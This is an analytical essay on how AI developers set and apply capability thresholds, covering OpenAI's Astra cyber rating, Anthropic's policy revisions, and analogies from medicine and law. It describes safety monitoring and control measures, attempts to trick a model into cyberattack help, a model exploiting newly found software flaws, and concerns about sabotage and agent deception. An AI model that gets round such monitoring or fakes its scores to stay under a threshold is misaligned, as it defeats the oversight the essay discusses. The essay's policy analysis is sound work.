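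Some measures did follow directly from the 7 August decision. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and it extended this to all of Astra's work with tools. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing the monitored work used. If the monitors detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they were expected to pause the work.

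On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

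This is stronger evidence than Anthropic had in either of its cases, because the testers watched the model do something very close to what the definition describes. Applying the definition still took judgement, because it requires "many" protected systems and the announcement describes successes against only a few. A few successes may be convincing if the targets are among the hardest available, but deciding whether they are also takes judgement.

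OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released Astra in September. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse them all, OpenAI added filters, closer checks on risky accounts and monitoring that can stop the model while it works.

OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to protect themselves.

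### How close the scores were to the line

Astra's threshold crossing looks the most like a natural break in capability. GPT-5.6 Sol had been at the High level, and the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network later separated the two models completely. Those results came out in December, three months after OpenAI's decision. They support the rating, but they don't show that OpenAI had put the threshold at a natural break.

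The large gap between the two models made the decision easier. If one model succeeds in 5% of attempts and the next in 95%, a company will reach the same decision whether its threshold is 30%, 50% or 70%. Anthropic's results were much closer to its thresholds. Opus 4 scored 63% in the planning trial, where the threshold was about 70%, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on the research test, where the threshold was 0.6. A small error in the test or a slightly different threshold could have changed the answer.

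How clear a threshold crossing looks can therefore depend on where the models' capabilities happen to fall relative to the threshold, so it is poor evidence about whether the ability develops in stages.

### Acting early, and rewriting the rules

Both companies can fairly say that acting before they were certain had benefits. Anthropic argued in 2025 that it could test and improve its safeguards before it needed them. In February 2026 it reported that the ASL-3 measures had proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and that its policy had led it to develop better filters. OpenAI had stronger controls around Astra before it knew the model was at the Critical level. The researcher writing for METR recommends the same approach, because good filters take months to build and a company that waits for a trial to show the danger will not have them ready in time.

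But acting early did less to convince others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed an important threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Because it was unsure whether its models had crossed one, it had only "a weak external case". A company that acts because it cannot rule out a danger shows outsiders that it is worried, without giving them evidence that they should worry too.

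Companies also find it harder to act on an uncertain danger as safeguards become more burdensome. A company can accept slightly higher computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions to guard against a danger that may not exist, but it will be much less willing to stop development. Anthropic noted that RAND considers its own highest security standard "currently not possible", and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic cited ambiguous thresholds, the political climate and requirements that a company could not meet alone as its reasons for rewriting its policy.

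Critics, however, argue that developers change their promises as their models approach the thresholds. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument about the release of Opus 4. Two months before the release, Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. On 14 May 2025, the same month as the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who might steal the model. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause.

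Anthropic calls its policy a living document and publishes a log of the changes, which is why critics can describe them so precisely. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, says that the company also disclosed alarming information that it did not have to. A first attempt at a threshold will contain mistakes, and a company that never corrected them would be following rules it knew to be wrong.

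Applying the old and new wording to the same model can show whether a change was a correction or a retreat. By this test, the change to the security standard was a retreat, because it let Anthropic meet the standard with the same protections by shortening the list of thieves they had to stop. The February rewrite was mixed. It moved Opus 4.6 away from the research threshold but still required Anthropic to argue that the model would not commit sabotage. The result for the April clarification depends on whether the original wording ever referred to researchers' productivity. Whenever Anthropic changes a threshold, it could state how its best model would have been rated under the old one.

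## Whether a threshold needs a natural boundary

A sceptic could say that developers were bound to end up arguing over scores just short of a line, because a line across a gradually growing ability is unsound to begin with. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

- An agent's abilities grow continuously, so there is no gap at the threshold.
- Without a gap, an agent just above the threshold is almost the same as one just below it.
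- A sound rule treats two cases very differently only when they are very different.
- A capability threshold is therefore unsound unless it happens to fall on a natural boundary.

Continuous growth is doubtful for some abilities. But if all abilities do grow continuously, an agent just above the threshold will be nearly equal in ability to one just below it. The two may still differ a lot in how much harm they could do, because harm may rise steeply with a small increase in ability.

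The demand that similar cases get similar treatment is the weakest part of the argument, because many safeguards come as whole packages. Suppose one package costs $12 million a year and prevents 80% of the harm from an agent. It is worth buying once the expected harm without it exceeds $15 million a year, since 80% of 15 is 12. Expected harm can rise smoothly past that figure without any abrupt change in the agent.

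Mistakes close to this line also cost little. If the expected harm is $14 million, the package prevents $11.2 million of it, so a company that buys it too early wastes only $0.8 million. Two nearly identical agents on opposite sides of the line get very different treatment, but either treatment is about equally good for each. Mistakes far from the line cost a lot. If the expected harm is $100 million, a company that goes without the package is $68 million worse off. Some places to draw the line can therefore be much better than others even if no exact point is special.

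All this takes for granted that somebody knows how harm rises with ability. Doctors have spent decades measuring a curve of that kind.

### Where eye damage begins

High blood sugar slowly damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Type 1 diabetes usually begins so abruptly that doctors can recognise it without an exact cut-off. (It seems less abrupt when doctors look earlier. Genuth, Palmer and Nathan note in *Classification and Diagnosis of Diabetes* that when researchers closely follow people at high risk, more than half of the new cases have no symptoms yet.) Type 2 diabetes, which makes up at least nine in ten cases, develops gradually, so somebody has to choose a cut-off.

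According to the *International Expert Committee Report on the Role of the A1C Assay* (2009), researchers first looked for the diabetes threshold in blood sugar measurements themselves. Among the Pima, a Native American people with a high risk of diabetes, the measurements had two peaks, as expected if there were a natural boundary. But nobody could find a clear dividing point between the peaks. Candidates for fasting blood sugar ranged from 120 to 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). Most other populations had only one peak. In 1979 an American expert group chose 140 mg/dl and admitted that it had made "an arbitrary decision".

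In 1997 another committee compared blood sugar with damage to the retina in three populations. In each, eye damage was rare at low blood sugar and then increased steadily from about the same level. The old cut-off was well above that level, so the committee lowered it to 126. Although blood sugar itself had no usable boundary, there seemed to be one in the damage it caused.

Even that boundary may be less sharp than it looked. Liew and Wong pointed out in Retina Today in 2008 that the older studies had relied on a doctor's examination or a single photograph, which miss much of the damage. When they used several photographs per person in three newer populations, they found some damage in between 7% and 13% of people below the cut-off. Damage increased gradually with blood sugar, without a consistent threshold.

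*Glycemic thresholds for diabetes-specific retinopathy* (2011) pooled nine studies of 44,623 people and counted only moderate or worse damage, a sensible choice because milder signs can also come from high blood pressure. The curve bent within a narrow range, from about 115 to 122 mg/dl. Liew and Wong had found no clearer threshold for moderate damage, but they had about a quarter as many people. Together, the two results probably best fit a fairly sharp bend without a step.

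The cut-off is useful even though it does a poor job of separating people with eye damage from those without it. Genuth and colleagues report that, in the pooled data, a cut-off of 126 mg/dl identified 76% of those with moderate or worse eye damage, but only 6.6% of the people above it had such damage. Most of the other people above it stand to benefit from avoiding damage later. David Nathan, who chaired the 2009 committee, warned against treating its cut-off for a newer blood test as an "absolute dividing line" (Healio, *Committee recommends HbA1c assay to diagnose diabetes*, 2009).

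AI developers are roughly where diabetes specialists were in 1979. They admit that their thresholds are matters of judgement, and they have no evidence equivalent to the eye photographs. The specialists had eighteen years and many patients from whom to learn that their threshold was too high. Developers who set a threshold for biological weapons too high may not get a chance to correct it.

### Birthdays and bumpy laws

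Lawmakers use age as a proxy for maturity, but different kinds of maturity develop at different ages. In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Reasoning and memory reached adult levels at about 16, while self-restraint was still developing after 18.

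No single age of adulthood fits both, but a legislature can set a lower age for decisions that people make calmly and with time to think, such as voting, and a higher one for situations that test their self-control. It has to decide which ability each right or duty requires, much as a developer has to decide which ability makes a cyberattack possible, and both can do so even if the ability develops gradually.

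The legal scholar Adam Kolber objects to many such lines. In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), he calls a law bumpy if a small change in the facts can cause a large change in the legal outcome. For example, a driver who was just careful enough owes nothing after an accident, while one who was slightly less careful may owe the full damages. Blame varies gradually, so Kolber thinks legal outcomes often should too, and that anyone who defends a bump should have a reason. He accepts that there are good reasons, such as the cost of making fine distinctions.

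This is a strong objection to all-or-nothing damages, since a court can award any sum. It is weaker against rules about things that are hard to divide, such as whether thieves can copy a model. But it does point to a real drawback of AI thresholds, because a company whose duties multiply at a success rate of 50% has a reason to present an agent that scores 49%. A natural boundary would help, because a company would find it hard to keep an agent just below the line if agents could not settle at intermediate levels.

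### Waiting until a child is ready

American schools once treated a threshold for teaching reading as a fact of nature. In 1931 Mabel Morphett and Carleton Washburne compared first-graders' progress in reading with their mental age, the age at which an average child gets the same test score. They recommended waiting until a mental age of six and a half to teach reading, and their figure became widely accepted. In 1937 Arthur Gates compared classes that used different methods and materials. In some, children learned to read at a mental age of about 5, while in others they needed to be well over 6, so the threshold depended partly on how children were taught.

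The idea of readiness persisted despite this. The psychologist Arnold Gesell had argued that children become ready mainly by maturing, and later in the century many schools used tests based on his work to decide who should wait a year. In 1986, Lorrie Shepard and Mary Lee Smith reviewed the research and found that children who had spent an extra year before first grade generally did little or no better afterwards than similar children who had not.

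An ordinary age limit for starting school is just as arbitrary, but nobody mistakes it for a finding about a particular child. Belief in a natural boundary made the readiness rule worse, because it gave teachers a reason to wait when they could have changed their teaching. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it thinks of its agent as not yet a "level 3 system" and so sees little reason to test it again after giving it better tools.

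### When to act without being sure

A company rarely knows for certain which side of a threshold its model is on. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold. Let C be the loss from applying unnecessary safeguards, and let L be the net loss from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards, after subtracting the burden they would have imposed.

If the company adds the safeguards, it regrets them only if the model is below the line, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. If it does not add them, its expected loss is pL. Adding them is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

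p > C / (C + L)

| Cost of missing a crossing (L) | Add safeguards when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same as C | 50% |
| 4 times C | 20% |
| 20 times C | about 5% |
| 100 times C | about 1% |

This is why a company might sensibly act because it "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous. If missing a crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act even when it is about 95% sure that the model is below the line. Claude Opus 4 scored 7 points below the line in its planning trial, with a margin of 13 points either way. If that margin was a 95% range, there was about a 15% chance that the true score was above the line. Stricter safeguards were then the right choice if L was 20 times C, but not if L was only 4 times C.

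The same formula shows why companies are slower to pause than to add filters. If a pause would prevent the same harm as filters but cost 20 times as much, filters would be justified when the danger is about 5% likely, but a pause only when it is about 95% likely.

Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" applies to any probability above zero, and no test can show that a probability is zero. In practice, staff decide how much doubt to accept, and outsiders can't see how much they accepted. A policy with a stated probability would be easier to criticise, and forecasters outside the company could make their own estimates.

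The formula's result also depends on whose losses are counted. A company pays for its safeguards, but most of the harm from a missed crossing would fall on other people. If L is 20 times C, the company should act when the probability of a crossing reaches 5%. But if it would bear only a tenth of L, it would serve its own interests by waiting until the probability reaches 33%. This is a better argument for giving outsiders a say in thresholds than any doubt about the company's honesty.

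L is small near the threshold, as in the $15 million example, and grows the further a model exceeds it. Instead of using a fixed value, the company should therefore average L over how far past the threshold the model might be, weighted by probability. An unlikely but very large overshoot can matter more than a likely small one.

### How wide a safety margin has to be

The formula applies on the day of a test, but agents keep improving between tests. If a company tests every 6 months and time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR measured, an agent's time horizon grows by a factor of about 3.2 between tests (2^(6/3.6)). A company with a threshold at a 16-hour time horizon therefore has to begin its safeguards, or much more frequent testing, when an agent reaches 5 hours. Otherwise the agent could test below the threshold in January and exceed it by July.

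| Time between tests | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 102-fold |

If progress becomes twice as fast, the company can keep the same margin by testing twice as often. If it keeps the old schedule, it needs a tenfold margin and has to act at about an hour and a half.

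The company also needs time to build safeguards. If that takes 3 months after a test, the margin must cover 9 months of growth, a factor of 5.7, and the starting point falls from 5 hours to 2.8. If customers might also double the agent's time horizon with better software, the starting point falls to 1.4 hours. These calculations depend on how fast the agent is improving and whether it will keep improving at that rate, and they don't require a natural boundary at 16 hours or anywhere else.

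The calculation fails if capability jumps between tests. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4.5 hours in January, just below the 5-hour margin. At the usual pace, it would reach about 14 hours by July, still under the 16-hour threshold. But if an undetected change in training doubles its horizon to 9 hours soon after the January test, ordinary growth takes it past 16 hours in early April. For about three months, the company has a model over the threshold, while its latest test result is still below the margin.

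A wider margin can allow for a jump of known size. To cover a sudden eightfold improvement as well as six months of growth, the company would need a margin of about 25-fold and would have to act at 38 minutes. Public agents passed that point long ago, so the margin would give no useful warning. The company would do better to schedule tests by training progress instead of by the calendar, and to test saved checkpoints whenever a related score starts to climb.

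The sceptic therefore has the role of continuity almost backwards. When capabilities grow gradually, people have to use judgement to decide where to put a threshold, but they can also leave a safety margin. A natural boundary would make that decision easier, though an agent might cross it without warning.

### Lines for ability and lines for risk

Whoever sets a threshold has to choose what it measures as well as where it goes. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think a risk threshold is the more principled choice, because society cares about the likelihood and size of harm. They cite an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Such limits can apply equally to different dangers, so that a company does not spend heavily on one and neglect another that is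 just as serious. Setting them in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

The difficulty is estimating the risk. Suppose a government will accept an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that a model leads to a catastrophic attack. Suppose also that analysts expect ten groups a year to try to build a weapon with the model's help, and expect police to stop nine in ten of those that succeed in building one. The model may then raise each group's chance of building a weapon by at most 1 in 10,000 (10 × 1/10 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000). If a hundred groups would try, the limit falls to 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows the number of groups that precisely, and a trial with 153 novices could not show whether AI helped or hindered them.

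Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that companies also have a reason to produce low risk estimates. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. A company would first state how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a model could lead to harm, and then work out which capabilities would take the risk over the limit.

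Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) reaches a similar position and calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between thresholds based on risk and those based on training compute. The Forum is an industry body whose members already use capability thresholds, so its preference is unsurprising, but its practical case is good. Testers can measure a capability more easily than a risk, and if developers and regulators agree on a threshold in advance, everyone can prepare for the same event. People who disagree about the probability of an attack can still agree on whether an agent broke into a test network.

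That agreement requires clear definitions. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects complaints that existing definitions are too loose, for instance that reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved" help with a weapon. When a company chooses a capability threshold, it also still makes guesses about the number of attackers or the quality of the police, often without writing them down.

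Defining thresholds by risk instead of capability would not provide a natural boundary either. Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours does not mark an abrupt change in the aircraft. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million years to one in 100 billion years, depending on the industry and country, and most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from elsewhere. These limits are useful because they give engineers a standard for what is safe enough.

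Experts on AI policy broadly accept capability thresholds but doubt that any single threshold can settle a decision. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 such experts, collected in autumn 2024. Each statement's score is their average agreement with it, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average |
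|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Developers should check thresholds at regular intervals | 1.41 |
| Capability thresholds should show when extra safeguards are needed | 1.21 |
| There should be several tiers of capability thresholds | 0.90 |
| Capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |
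| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents from private companies were neutral on whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (−0.08), while other respondents mostly agreed (0.70). The experts also agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate at which level of capability (1.13). This is arguably a bigger problem than the lack of a natural boundary, because even a well-placed threshold is of little use if the safeguards it triggers don't work.

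The survey is weaker evidence that thresholds are a good idea at all. Schuett and colleagues did not ask this directly, and they concede that their questions may have implied that thresholds are a good idea. They also did not ask whether a threshold needs a natural boundary.

### Raising safeguards by degrees

Kolber's objection is a reason to make the response smoother, which several industries already do by using two thresholds instead of one. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, a common rule requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The experts in the survey liked this idea for AI (0.90). Critics find the rule vague, and an operator who wants to save money can argue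 at length about what "grossly" means.

Doctors also use a middle band. They call a fasting blood sugar of 100 to 125 mg/dl prediabetes, although the risk of developing diabetes rises continuously through that range. People in the band can get advice and closer checks without the full treatment for diabetes. But the extra category adds another boundary to argue over. For the newer A1C blood test, one expert body starts the band at 5.7% and another at 6.0%.

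Agents offer more room for gradual measures than chatbots do, because a developer can control what they have access to. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. A company worried about payment fraud could let a weak agent make payments of up to $1,000 without approval, then lower the limit to $100 and later to zero as tests show agents becoming better at deception. Each step is small, so misplacing one does little harm. The company could also monitor a larger share of the agent's work at each step.

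Pistillo proposes adding earlier thresholds based on the ability itself. He would break each dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities", the skills it requires, and attach safeguards to those. The order in which an agent acquires them would be partly fixed by definition, as in Brainerd's measurement sequences. That makes the order poor evidence of natural stages but useful for a warning system, since an agent that lacks a required skill can't have the full ability. The warning fails if the agent finds a route that doesn't need the missing skill, or if a person supplies it. There will also be false alarms, because an agent can have every required skill and still be unable to combine them.

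Pistillo wants international bodies to standardise the list, and notes that such a standard usually takes about three years. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow about a thousandfold in that time. He suggests that developers first agree on a shorter list among themselves, which seems the only realistic way to begin.

Gradual measures also have a political drawback. If a company promises to become steadily more careful, no one can ever point to a day when it broke that promise. With a fixed threshold, a regulator, journalist or employee can ask whether the agent passed the test and whether the safeguards were in place. Some safeguards, such as protection against theft, can't be gradual, so the company needs a definite threshold for them. It can still adjust spending limits and monitoring on either side of that threshold.
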